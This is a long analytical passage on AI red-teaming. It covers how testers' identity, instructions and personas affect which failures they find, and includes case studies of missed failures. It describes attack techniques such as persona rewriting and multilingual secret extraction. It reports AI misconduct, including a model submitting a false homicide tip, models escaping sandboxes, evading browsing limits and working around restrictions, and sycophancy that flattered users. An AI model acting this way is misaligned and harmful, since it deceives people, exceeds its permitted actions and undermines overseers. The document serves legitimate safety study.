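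Some participants believed that an outsider could not have asked such penetrating questions. They may be right, but the study included no outsiders, so we can't tell what outsiders would have missed. The researchers also supplied attack templates, and most participants kept them open as they worked. The most common strategy, asking the chatbot to play a prejudiced character, came from one of these templates. An outsider with the same templates and a few newspaper articles about the prejudice might have done nearly as well, as STAR's outsiders did. The success rate is also hard to interpret because the participants judged their own attacks, so anyone who was quicker to see prejudice in a reply would also have seemed better at provoking it.

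The Korean participants' judgements don't entirely fit the pattern in STAR. They often faulted a chatbot for not rebutting a prejudiced remark, whereas in STAR this complaint seemed more typical of outsiders. Some also made themselves classify statistical arguments that upset them as safe, because they wanted to be objective. Lived experience may help someone notice a failure, but people who know they have a personal stake may discount their own reactions.

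The work distressed the participants. They rated their distress from 0 to 100 before and after the task, and the average increase was slightly larger than the standard deviation of the individual changes, which is a large effect. Negative feelings increased and participants' regard for their own group fell, although their personal self-esteem did not change significantly. Five of the 20 reacted badly enough that the researchers recommended follow-up support. One said that a chatbot's insults felt like "the whole world is speaking to me", because the chatbot had learned from society.

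This happened even though the researchers had screened out applicants who showed signs of trauma and watched for distress throughout. Kim and colleagues had no comparison group, so they could not tell how much of the distress came from being the target, since reading abuse of other people is unpleasant too. Anthropic's crowdworkers generally reported enjoying their task, but Anthropic had encouraged them to choose topics they could tolerate, while the Korean participants had to provoke contempt for people like themselves. Even so, 14 of the 20 Korean participants said the session was too short.

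Singapore's exercise shows more directly how background can change what testers look for. IMDA started the discussion with categories from a benchmark designed around American social biases, then asked participants which kinds of bias worried them most at home. The Indian team's first choice was caste, which was not on the list. Age was on the list, but the Vietnamese participants were concerned about prejudice against the young, because Vietnamese people generally consider older people wiser. A tester looking only for prejudice against old people would miss that. The countries also ranked familiar categories differently. For example, gender was a priority in Japan but not in Malaysia. But these discussions had no control group of outsiders either, and an American who knew something about India could have thought of caste.

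Participants then tested chatbots in English and in their regional languages. Annotators accepted 67 percent of the failures that participants reported in regional languages, compared with 49 percent of those in English. IMDA takes this as a sign that safeguards are weaker in other languages, but notes that participants' fluency affected the results. The gap may also reflect who judged the attempts, since an annotator from each country scored the regional-language ones and staff affiliated with IMDA scored the English ones. If the local annotators were better at recognising prejudice, or more lenient, the gap would have appeared even if the chatbots were equally safe in every language. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) describes how inconsistent judgements of harm make red-teaming results hard to compare.

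The 2026 challenge largely avoided that problem. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) reports that over 80 people from 14 countries tried to extract hidden data from simulated apps. An attempt succeeded if it obtained a particular secret, so nobody needed a theory of harm to recognise a success. One participant needed more than an hour and 58 techniques to get an app's secret in English, but got it immediately in Khmer. One participant's result isn't strong evidence, especially since extracting the secret in English would have given them a better idea of what to ask in Khmer. But it fits with Gaikwad's experiment, in which machine-translated requests exposed failures absent in English. So a team may not need native speakers to elicit such failures, though it would still need them to judge many of the answers.

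The two challenges had the same organiser and many of the same partner institutes, but one collected examples of prejudice and the other leaked secrets. The organiser had changed the target, which was enough to ensure that participants would find different failures.

### Is it the profession that matters?

National background and profession are hard to separate in these exercises. IMDA describes its 2024 participants as cultural and linguistic experts who mostly did not specialise in AI. But the University of Tokyo (2024) reports that the six from Japan came from two universities, a research centre for language models, Japan's AI Safety Institute and a deep learning association. A failure that the Japanese team found might be due partly to its members' upbringing in Japan and partly to their work on AI.

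DICES comes closest to comparing professionals with lay people, though only on recognizing failures. Google's trust and safety experts, who write the guidelines for raters and oversee safety evaluations, also judged the 350 conversations. In 30 percent of them, the expert saw a failure and the majority of lay raters did not, while the reverse happened in 4 percent. The share of conversations judged unsafe was therefore 26 percentage points higher for the experts than for the lay majority. In STAR, the gap between group members and outsiders on hate speech was nine points.

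The two studies used different conversations and questions, so comparing their results doesn't show that profession matters three times as much as demographics. DICES also compared experts with the majority vote of lay raters, so a conversation counted as safe even if 50 of the 104 lay raters considered it unsafe. Much of the apparent difference between experts and lay people could therefore come from discarding the lay minority. The experts had written the guidelines, which gave them an advantage in judging whether a conversation broke them, but not necessarily in noticing harms the guidelines leave out.

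Expertise should matter more when the subject is technical. Ganguli and colleagues were unsure whether their crowdworkers could tell working instructions for making a bomb or methamphetamine from useless ones. According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), rewording the same dangerous content changed harm ratings by 100 points in some cases, which suggests that annotators were responding to the wording rather than the danger. OpenAI expects that judging outputs will require more knowledge as models improve. STAR employed medical professionals and fact-checkers to judge conversations in their fields, but it used deliberately mismatched annotators only to study demographics, so it can't show what a lay annotator would have missed in a conversation about medicine.

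Other claims about profession rest on weaker evidence. Kim and colleagues mention earlier work in which medical professionals helped test healthcare AI and identified serious clinical risks that technical teams had overlooked. This is plausible, but people added to a team usually find new problems, whatever their profession. The usability evaluators in the previous section found different problems even though they shared a profession.

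Williams and Scurrell argue in *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) that companies' internal red teams consist mostly of adult technical professionals, who test for failures they can imagine happening to themselves. A security researcher may recognise a message as manipulation when a child would take it for friendly conversation. In one of their examples, from 2021, a voice assistant told a ten-year-old to touch a coin to a live plug. Their argument concerns age as much as profession, and they don't test whether a team that included paediatricians or specialists in ageing would find more of these failures. A technical team could also catch the coin advice if told to consider children.

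People who study red teaming disagree about what it is. In interviews for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), one researcher described it as using one language model to attack another, while another distinguished their own work from "technological red teaming". Participants also emphasised long conversations that reflect a social setting, which the usual single-prompt tests leave out. If security specialists and social scientists have different ideas of red teaming, they will probably test different things. But the interviews record what people think about red teaming, and someone with an unusual definition might still find the usual failures.

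No published experiment appears to have compared the failures that security specialists, doctors and lay testers find when given the same system, instructions, tools and time. Such an experiment would need several people from each profession, because some workers in Ganguli's crowd were consistently much better than others at provoking harmful answers. Each group would also have to judge the other groups' conversations without knowing who had produced them. If doctors found clinical failures that the security specialists had overlooked in their own conversations, that would suggest doctors are better at recognising such failures, whereas if those conversations contained none, the doctors' advantage would be in provoking them.

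The experimenters would also have to decide how much to tell the testers. Instructions as detailed as STAR's might make the professions look more alike than they are, because everyone would be working from the experimenters' threat model. With no instructions, a doctor might assume that the job was to test medical advice. Instructions are much easier to vary than professions, particularly when language models play the testers, and Feffer and colleagues did this in their 2026 experiment.

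## Does it matter what testers are told to look for?

A red team's instructions are the part of its threat model written down for the testers. To find out how much the wording affects the results, Feffer and colleagues first reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 using people and 190 using automated attackers. They found thirteen ways in which the instructions and set-up varied. Some concern the text, such as its length, whether it names a particular risk, and whether it includes examples or a definition of harm. Others concern the conditions, such as the testers' expertise, time limit and pay.

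The instructions and time given to testers varied widely. One automated attacker worked from a single line of text and another from more than 500 words. Human testers had between thirty minutes and two weeks. Some organisers let testers decide what counted as harmful, while others gave them a list of categories with criteria for each. Two teams looking for the same kind of harm in the same system could therefore have received instructions with almost nothing in common.

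### 45 sets of instructions

For their experiment, Feffer and colleagues took five real sets of instructions for human testers from Anthropic (the ones its crowdworkers used), Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute. A language model rewrote each set to focus on physical harm, psychological harm or harm to people's autonomy. Each rewrite named either that whole domain, a subdomain, or one specific harm within the subdomain. This produced 45 sets of instructions, one for each combination of original set, domain and level of detail.

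The same small language model was the tester throughout, writing 100 attack prompts for each set of instructions. An automated procedure refined the prompts and tried them on five target models. Of the 22,500 attacks, 20,812 produced usable results. Another model scored each reply on a ten-point scale, with six or more counting as a success. The tester, procedure and judge stayed the same, so differences in success should come from the instructions, the targets or chance.

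Several things differed between one set of instructions and the next, so the researchers separated their effects with a mixed model. In simplified form it is

log(p / (1 − p)) = average + instruction properties + domain + template + target model,

where p is the chance that an attack succeeds and p / (1 − p) is its odds. The instruction properties are level of detail, length, examples and definitions, and the model estimates an effect for each. For domains, templates and targets, it estimates how widely they spread around the average. This makes it possible to compare how much the choice of harm matters with how much the choice of target matters.

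About 17 percent of all the attacks succeeded. A typical change of domain multiplied the odds of success by about 1.24, which would raise the success rate from 17 to about 20 percent. A typical change of target model multiplied the odds by about 1.31, which would raise the rate from 17 to about 21 percent. Both factors are rough estimates, because there were only three domains and five targets.

| Property of the instructions | Attacks that succeeded |
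|---|---|
| Named a whole domain of harm | 18.3% |
| Named a subdomain | 16.1% |
| Named one specific harm | 17.3% |
| Short | 18.0% |
| Medium length | 14.9% |
| Long | 19.2% |
| With examples | 21.7% |
| Without examples | 14.4% |
| With definitions of harm | 15.1% |
| Without definitions of harm | 18.7% |

The largest gap is between instructions with and without examples. Feffer and colleagues suggest that an example gives the attacker a pattern to imitate, while a definition of harm may trigger refusals. But the experimenters did not test the same template with and without examples or definitions, because the rewriting left those features unchanged. The overall rates imply that about two of the five templates had examples, so the comparison is between two templates and three others that also differed from them in many other ways. The figures for definitions have the same weakness.

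The experimenters controlled how detailed the instructions were, but they used only one subdomain and one specific harm in each domain. Attacks on one target, GLM-5.2, succeeded 13.9 percent of the time when the instructions named physical harm in general, and about 5 percent of the time when they were narrower. Narrow instructions may have hampered the attacker, or GLM-5.2 may have been well trained to refuse those particular harms. For psychological harm, the most specific instructions had the highest success rate, at 22.7 percent. Determining whether precision itself makes a difference would require testing several specific harms per domain.

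The main patterns held when the researchers repeated the experiment with a proprietary frontier model. More attacks succeeded when that model was the attacker and fewer when it was the target.

### Is coverage a design decision?

Feffer and colleagues conclude that "coverage is largely a design decision, not a discovery". They argue that if a red team reports few harms of some kind, its instructions may be partly responsible, and that no exercise can certify the absence of harms its instructions left out. This is sensible advice, but their experiment doesn't test it. All 45 sets of instructions named a harm, and the judge scored whether a reply was harmful without sorting it by kind. Coverage depends on whether an attacker sent to find one kind of harm, such as physical harm, also finds others, such as psychological harm, and we can't tell that from the results. There is some reason to expect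 that attackers would find other kinds, since Porter's software reviewers, who concentrated on one class of defect, were no worse at detecting the others.

The effect of the domain may also reflect differences in safety training. Physical harm had the lowest success rate on every target, and Feffer and colleagues note that this fits with developers concentrating their safety training on it. If so, success rates would differ between domains even if the wording had no influence on how the attacker searched. Naming another harm also changes the problem itself, whereas a framing effect in psychology means that people respond differently to the same problem when it is described differently.

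The four instruction properties explained about 6 percent of the variance in whether attacks succeeded. Domain, template and target model brought the total to about 10 percent, and most of the remaining variation lies between individual attempts. Six percent is not negligible, given how hard it is to predict from any factor whether a single attack will work. By the published variances, the target model accounts for only about 2 percent, and few people would say the choice of model makes no difference.

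The experiment therefore supports the narrower conclusion that instructions affect how often a tester produces a harm it was sent to find. This fits the weak claim that threat models change the odds of noticing a failure. A published success rate also means little without the tester's instructions, since the same attacker and targets produced rates of 14 percent and 22 percent under different templates.

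Researchers could test coverage more directly with the existing data, which Feffer and colleagues offer on request. This would mean labeling each harmful reply by the kind of harm it contained and counting how many fell outside the assigned domain. The result might not apply to people, because the experiment had no human testers and language models are very sensitive to wording. A person might ignore a narrow brief, as some of Basili's experienced developers did when they went back to their old way of reading.

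### What testers tried and what users reported

Another way to look for gaps is to compare what testers tried with what went wrong for users. Weidinger and colleagues did this with four collections of conversations. Three came from red teams: their own STAR exercise, Anthropic's crowdworkers and a three-day public contest at the hacker conference DEF CON in August 2023. The fourth contained conversations that users of a proprietary model had flagged in 2023. The researchers took up to 4,000 conversations from each collection, used software to sort them into twenty groups by similarity, and labeled each group. The table shows six of the twenty groups, with shares calculated from the published counts.

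| Theme | Flagged by users | Anthropic | DEF CON | STAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice and recommendations | 30.1% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| Image analysis and software | 13.5% | under 0.1% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Inability to respond | 5.3% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0% |
| Requests for help with malicious acts | 0.4% | 21.2% | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| Gender and race bias | 2.1% | 3.7% | 1.2% | 25.5% |
| Passwords and account security | 2.6% | 0.2% | 12.3% | 0.3% |

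The top three themes contain 49 percent of the conversations that users flagged (1,548 of 3,165), but 0.6 percent of Anthropic's red-team conversations, 0.7 percent of DEF CON's and 1.3 percent of STAR's.

STAR's testers mostly kept to the topics they were assigned, and 56 percent of their conversations fell under gender and race bias, racism, or medicine and wellness. Testers in the other two exercises had more freedom, but what they tested was no closer to what users complained about. Anthropic's crowdworkers concentrated on malicious requests, explicit stories and crime, while DEF CON's contestants often tried to extract passwords and personal data. Weidinger and colleagues take this as a sign that open-ended instructions don't produce broader coverage than detailed ones. Testers without a detailed brief may default to the misuse and security frames, although anyone who has agreed to attack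 a chatbot is likely to adopt those frames whatever the instructions.

The comparison doesn't show that red teams miss half of all failures, because a theme is only a subject. A conversation about travel advice could contain a serious failure or none. Users also flag answers that merely annoy them. The models and interfaces differed. For example, STAR's testers could not upload documents, so they had little chance of finding faults in image analysis. The software may also have grouped some conversations by style instead of subject.

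Users' complaints also miss some failures, because someone who gets help with a crime has no reason to flag the conversation. That could explain why malicious requests make up only 0.4 percent of flagged conversations, and it gives red teams a good reason to spend time on them. Still, a company that relied on any of these three exercises would have learned very little about bad advice to honest users.

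### Giving the tester a persona

Developers can also keep the same list of harms but change the tester's persona. In *Persona Teaming*, Deng, Kim and colleagues (2025) tried this with an automated program that rewrites known harmful requests using set combinations of risk category and attack style. They had a language model rewrite the requests in character as an expert (such as a political strategist) or an ordinary user (such as a yoga instructor). In other runs, the model invented a suitable persona for each request. GPT-4o wrote the prompts, answered them and judged the answers. In *PersonaTeaming*, Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on six target models.

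The variety score in the table runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when prompts share fewer words.

| Persona | Success, 2025 | Variety, 2025 | Success, 2026 | Variety, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 0.61 | 15.3% | 0.59 |
| Political strategist | 18% | 0.49 | about 21% | 0.55 |
| Historical revisionist | 28% | 0.51 | 25.7% | 0.58 |
| Stay-at-home mother | 13% | 0.60 | 14.3% | 0.57 |
| Yoga instructor | 13% | 0.54 | 13.3% | 0.63 |
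| Invented experts | 23% | 0.62 | 22.3% | 0.63 |
| Invented ordinary users | 15% | 0.67 | 16.0% | 0.67 |

Expert personas raised the success rate in both studies. The two fixed ordinary-user personas seemed to help slightly in 2025, but across six models they did worse than no persona. Invented ordinary-user personas produced the most varied prompts in both studies.

More varied prompts don't necessarily reveal more kinds of failure, because two requests for the same harmful thing count as varied if they use different words. Every persona also used the same risk categories and original requests, so a persona could change how the program asked for a harm but could not add a new harm to the list, the way the Indian team in Singapore had with caste. Even the yoga instructor persona had instructions to turn each request into a new harmful one. The program therefore stayed within the misuse frame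 and never tested what happens when a yoga instructor asks an honest question and gets a bad answer.

The 2026 study also gave the method to 11 people who test AI systems for a living. They spent about ten minutes rewriting prompts by hand, ten using preset categories, and then thirty writing personas and working with the results. Ten of the 11 used themselves as one of their personas. Participants who wrote in the first person were more reluctant to escalate harmful content, which was easier to do with an invented character. One who wrote in the first person said, "Writing 'I' felt too close."

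All 11 participants were surprised by some of the prompts from their own personas and thought they would not have tried those directions themselves. This is the best evidence in either study that a persona can widen a search, but it is based on the participants' impressions. Nobody counted whether they found kinds of harm they had missed earlier. Everyone also did the three sessions in the same order, so they had twenty minutes of practice before using the personas, and then had more time. One participant complained that most of the prompts sounded like an outsider describing a group, which is a serious drawback if the persona is meant to represent a member of that group.

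Participants who wrote more personas tended to have fewer successful attacks (a correlation of −0.68), while those who spent more effort editing the resulting prompts tended to have more (0.79). With so few participants, these correlations are only weak evidence.

### Where the list of harms comes from

Deng's program drew its original requests from HarmBench, an existing collection, so other researchers had decided what it would look for before anyone wrote a persona. This is common. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* is based on interviews with 22 people about the datasets they use to provoke failures. Twelve had created their own, and the ten who had reused an existing one usually adopted its definition of harm and rarely questioned it.

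The interviews show how people can narrow the list of harms as they build a dataset. One participant took mostly requests for illegal suggestions from an existing dataset, because this category seemed "most important and most straightforward", and included fewer about fake celebrity news. Another kept only the prompts whose replies a safety classifier judged harmful, which would have removed any harm the classifier didn't recognise. A third team built a dataset about social stigmas and kept the stigmas that seemed reasonable to the team and to people living in the United States. Each choice is defensible, but someone who downloads the dataset may never learn what its makers left out.

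Twenty of the 22 participants treated red teaming as a search for prompts that work among a vast number of possible ones. Several cared a great deal about coverage, which one described as covering "the whole space of possible queries", but a team could search very thoroughly for prompts about bomb-making and never ask about anything else. Nineteen studied only single prompts and replies. None had worked on red teaming with an expert from outside computer science, although some had worked with biologists or cognitive scientists on other projects.

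Researchers don't always accept the prompts and risk categories they inherit. One participant removed 100 copyright prompts from HarmBench because he disagreed with their labels. Another started from conversations that real users had posted online and sorted them into six types of risk afterwards. This approach can reveal harms nobody expected, but the researcher still has to recognise them. The sample provides little evidence about large companies, since fifteen participants were doctoral students and only three worked in industry.

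Testing software can also limit what testers look for. CSET examined 23 tools, 18 of which could run tests on a model directly. Some, like Garak, come with a fixed set of prompts. Others, like Inspect from the UK's AI Security Institute, let a team supply its own tests but require it to write code. A team of doctors or social workers without a programmer may therefore have to accept the toolmaker's threat model.

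The tools also affect whether testers recognize failures. More than half of the 18 tools used an AI model to score the replies, and CSET found nothing in any of the documentation about how reliable those scores were. None of the tools explicitly supported human scoring. Many save the full exchanges, so a team can still read them if it chooses to and finds the time. CSET's survey covered tools that people in the field had brought to its attention, and it did not measure what the tools' users missed.

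### Benchmarks and the law

A regulator with its own list of risks can check whether existing tests cover them. The European Union has such a list in the code of practice for its AI Act, which turns the law's principles into commitments for developers of the most powerful models. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) compared 194,955 questions from six benchmarks with 22 items in the code. The items comprise 13 capabilities (things a model can do, such as helping with a cyberattack) and nine propensities (things it tends to do, such as discriminating). The researchers used a language model to sort the questions, after checking it against a sample of 597 that people had sorted.

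On average, the benchmarks devoted 61.6 percent of their relevant questions to the tendency to hallucinate and 31.2 percent to unreliable performance. None of the nearly 200,000 questions tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy itself or develop AI autonomously, so a developer could run them all and still have no evidence about the risks that worry many people most.

The choice of benchmarks explains much of this result. Most of the six test general knowledge and reasoning, and one of them, MMLU, supplied 115,700 of the questions. The researchers left out coding and mathematics tests, which they considered to have little direct relevance to safety. They also left out SecureBio, a specialised test that their own review found in use at OpenAI and Anthropic. The absence of questions about self-replication applies only to these six benchmarks, and developers can test for it in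 other ways, including red teaming. Prandi and colleagues conclude only that public benchmarks are insufficient on their own.

The comparison also leaves out affordances, which the code covers alongside capabilities and propensities. Affordances are the ways a model's interface, users and setting make some outcomes more likely. The structural frame would apply here, but Prandi and colleagues did not sort any questions into this category.

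## Which AI failures did developers' own tests miss, and why?

Developers do much of their testing in private, so outsiders rarely learn what it missed. Occasionally a developer publishes an account, or someone outside the company finds the failure first. A narrow threat model is only one reason a test can miss something. Managers may overrule a tester who saw the problem, perhaps because they want to launch. Testers may look for the right thing with poor tools. Some failures are so rare that they appear only after millions of people use a system.

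These explanations should leave different traces. If nobody at a company had thought of a failure, there should be no record of a warning, and a simple test designed for that failure should expose it. If managers ignored evidence, someone must have raised a concern before the launch.

### A flattering update

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people and also endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Researchers call this tendency to please the user sycophancy. Users soon complained, as The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reported. By Sunday OpenAI agreed that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and started restoring the previous version on Monday.

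According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had passed several kinds of test, but none specifically measured sycophancy. Automated tests covered skills such as mathematics and coding. Expert staff also talked to the model in what they called "vibe checks". The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned direct harm by a malicious user, although OpenAI also checked answers on subjects like suicide and health. A small number of users tried the update in an A/B test, which compares people's responses to two versions.

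OpenAI already recognized sycophancy as a risk, but the tests that decided whether to launch didn't check for it. Its Model Spec, a document describing how its models should behave, discourages sycophancy, and staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time. The misuse frame therefore doesn't seem to fully explain the miss, even though a person who enjoys a compliment isn't malicious. OpenAI did measure hallucination and deception, but used those measurements more to track progress than to stop a release.

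Some expert testers also warned that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because users in the A/B test liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. This is the clearest case here of ignored evidence, but how the testers framed the problem probably made it easier to ignore. Some were more concerned about the change in tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. A manager can dismiss a complaint about tone more easily than a report that the model encourages angry people to act on impulse.

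The A/B test had a different weakness. It counted users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of ratings OpenAI had partly used to train the update. If users rate flattery highly, training on their ratings makes the model more flattering, and the flattering model then scores better in the test. Testing on more users would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong answer. Users noticed the problem within days, so rarity doesn't explain why the test missed it.

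Commercial pressure is harder to judge. In its account, OpenAI mentions no deadline or competitor and attributes the decision to users' approval. But a company selling a chatbot also wants that approval for commercial reasons, so commercial interests can affect how managers weigh the evidence even if nobody pushes for a launch.

OpenAI's remedies suggest it thought both its tests and its launch decision had failed. It began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also promised to block launches over personality or reliability problems, even when A/B results were good and the only evidence of a problem was a tester's impression.

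### Emotional reliance in long conversations

OpenAI first explained GPT-4o's sycophancy by saying it had focused on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time, according to a statement reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). The same explanation fits a more serious gap in its testing. In May 2025 the company said it was researching emotional reliance on chatbots but had not made this part of its pre-launch checks.

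Adam Raine, 16, had died by suicide that April. Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* reports that his parents sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, confirmed his suicidal thoughts and helped him write a note. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* describes news reports of several such deaths, often of teenagers who had confided in a chatbot over thousands of messages. Incident databases count these cases unevenly, as the next section explains. Families and journalists drew attention to the failure and had to reconstruct it after the harm was done.

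OpenAI's tests covered suicide but apparently gave too little weight to long conversations. In *Helping people when they need it most*, published in August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and could weaken in long ones. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a crisis line when someone first mentioned suicide, then give an answer it should have withheld many messages later. A test with one question and one reply can't elicit this failure. Such a test is a weak tool, but choosing it also reflects an assumption that the harm is contained in a single reply. Most of the dataset researchers in the interviews described earlier worked the same way.

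Emotional reliance is even harder to test for this way. A chatbot could give kind, accurate replies for months while its user gradually stops talking to friends. A reviewer who reads those replies one at a time may find nothing to mark as a failure.

In October 2025, in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, OpenAI said it was adding emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for future models. It estimated that about 0.15 percent of weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and that a similar share had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. ChatGPT had over 800 million weekly users, so each group included more than a million people. An A/B test with 1,000 users would include only one or two people from each group in a typical week, too few to noticeably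 change the average satisfaction score.

Scale explains part of this failure, in a way it doesn't for the flattering update. But OpenAI could learn about emotional reliance without millions of users. In March 2025 it published research with the MIT Media Lab that included a four-week trial with nearly 1,000 people. That group was large enough because the researchers asked participants about reliance directly. OpenAI announced the new standard tests seven months later. Until then, its researchers were studying emotional reliance, but the company didn't routinely check for it before releasing models. As far as its public accounts show, it hadn't overruled a particular warning.

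The new tests also depend on disputed judgements. Clinicians who helped OpenAI evaluate replies in these conversations agreed with each other only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

### A false tip to the police

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic was running an automated test in which Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, invented tasks on randomly selected web pages and carried them out. On PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a Philadelphia police site, the model filled in a tip form for an unsolved homicide. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page, but the page contained no description, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

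Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, "but the instructions did not rule out form submissions". This list of forbidden actions was a small threat model that did not include submitting a false witness statement.

The police did not notice either. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that their site marked the message as spam and never forwarded it, and that they learned of it on October 7, when Anthropic told them. They called the delay "unacceptable". The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reported a delay of two months, though the two dates are nearly twelve weeks apart. The spam filter limited the harm, but it also removed the best chance of an outside complaint.

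During those weeks Anthropic was searching hard for a different kind of failure. In July OpenAI had revealed that its models had escaped a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that this prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests, where it found three incidents involving real systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes the monitors it then ran over other recent tests to find cases where a model had broken out of its sandbox or used a mistake in the sandbox's setup. Anthropic also built a program that blocks escape attempts and unexpected internet access as they happen.

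These monitors would have had little to detect in Haiku's false tip. Haiku had been assigned to browse the open web, so it had neither escaped nor gained access that Anthropic hadn't intended. A focus on security therefore seems a good explanation for why the extra scrutiny did not reveal the tip sooner.

Weak tools explain another miss from the same period. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says that the first review used an AI agent to find relevant transcripts, and the agent missed a set of runs with internet access. Staff found these runs in August while preparing files for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. The runs contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic had been looking for this kind of failure, but the set of transcripts it reviewed was incomplete.

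The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts. A program selected 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others "of similar or worse severity". The false tip had already happened but was not among them, perhaps because the scan didn't cover that run or because Claude ranked the tip below the threshold. The frame matters more at this volume because nobody can read 481 million transcripts, so whoever designs the filter decides which two percent a person or model examines closely.

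Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, sorts the newly disclosed behaviour into four groups:

- using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to evade limits on a browsing tool

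Anthropic calls most of this "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task. That description doesn't fit the false tip well, because no restriction seems to have blocked the task.

The report says these cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the earlier cybersecurity incidents. That is reasonable if severity means damage to computer systems, but the Philadelphia police talked about victims, grieving families and investigators. A structural reviewer might also ask how useful a public tip line would be if many companies' AI agents filled in forms on random websites. Anthropic has since switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it is sure its monitoring can catch such behaviour, and it is changing Claude's training.

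### Errors hidden in an average

An older case involves software that classifies faces as male or female. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's *Gender Shades* (2018) tested commercial systems from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ on photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. Microsoft's system classified 93.7 percent of all the faces correctly. It made no mistakes on lighter-skinned men but misclassified 20.8 percent of darker-skinned women.

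A company that checked only overall accuracy could easily miss this failure, especially with the test photographs available at the time. In one widely used collection, about 86 percent of the people had lighter skin. Buolamwini and Gebru exposed the failure by testing a more balanced set of faces and breaking down the results by skin type and gender together. They needed only the access any customer could buy.

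*Actionable Auditing* (2019), by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini, repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies.

| Company | Errors on darker-skinned women, first audit | Errors on darker-skinned women, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% |

All three companies in the first audit had released new versions within about seven months of it. Improvement this fast suggests that they could have reduced the errors earlier, and that the main obstacle was not technical. The case fits fairly well with the explanation that developers had not thought to look for this failure, because a simple test designed for it exposed it immediately. But the companies had not published their internal tests, so someone may have known about the errors and failed to get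 them fixed.

Amazon and Kairos are harder to excuse because, by the time of the second audit, the problem had been public for half a year and anyone could have run a similar test. Not knowing to look for the problem can't fully explain their failure. Public embarrassment may have pushed the audited companies to act more than information did. However, there are no earlier figures for Amazon and Kairos, so their systems might also have been improving already.

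### Two companies test each other's models

None of these cases shows what a different set of tests would have found on the same model. Anthropic and OpenAI came close to trying this in the summer of 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models. Both published the results in August. The companies relaxed some of the safeguards around the models, so the tests mainly concerned the behaviour of the models themselves.

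Anthropic tested the models in simulated scenarios for cooperation with misuse, sycophancy, sabotage and self-preservation, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). Some scenarios covered less common subjects, including whistleblowing and what Anthropic called "bizarre behavior". OpenAI (2025) mainly tested whether Claude obeyed the right instructions, resisted jailbreaks, made things up or schemed. OpenAI ran its own models through the same tests.

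| OpenAI's test | Result for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts between a developer's instructions and a user's | Best of all the models | Red teamers had found the prompts by attacking OpenAI's models |
| Jailbreaks | Somewhat behind OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini | On one benchmark, grading errors explained most of the gap |
| Hallucination | Refused to answer up to 70% of the time | Accuracy was still low when Claude did answer |
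| Scheming | Sonnet 4 was among the best, but Opus 4 did worse | Each model did especially well or badly on particular subsets |

Some results probably reflect the models themselves rather than how they were tested. OpenAI's o3, which reasons step by step before answering, did well in both companies' tests, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which don't reason this way, were easier to misuse in both. The companies used different methods, so their agreement makes it less likely that the methods produced these results.

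Other results depended on the test. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, o4-mini was one of the more robust models, but in Anthropic's scenarios it was among the more willing to cooperate with abuse. OpenAI's jailbreaks often disguised a forbidden request, for instance by encoding it or putting it in the past tense, whereas Anthropic simulated a situation in which someone wanted harmful help. A developer that ran only the jailbreak tests could have concluded that o4-mini was fairly safe from misuse. The comparison is imperfect because the companies also used different graders and prompts.

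OpenAI warns that its tests of conflicting instructions may have favoured Claude. Red teamers had found the test prompts by hand while looking for weaknesses in specific OpenAI models, and OpenAI then replayed the same conversations to Claude. Prompts that exploit one model's weaknesses may miss another's, so Claude's good score may partly reflect the red teamers' focus on OpenAI's models.

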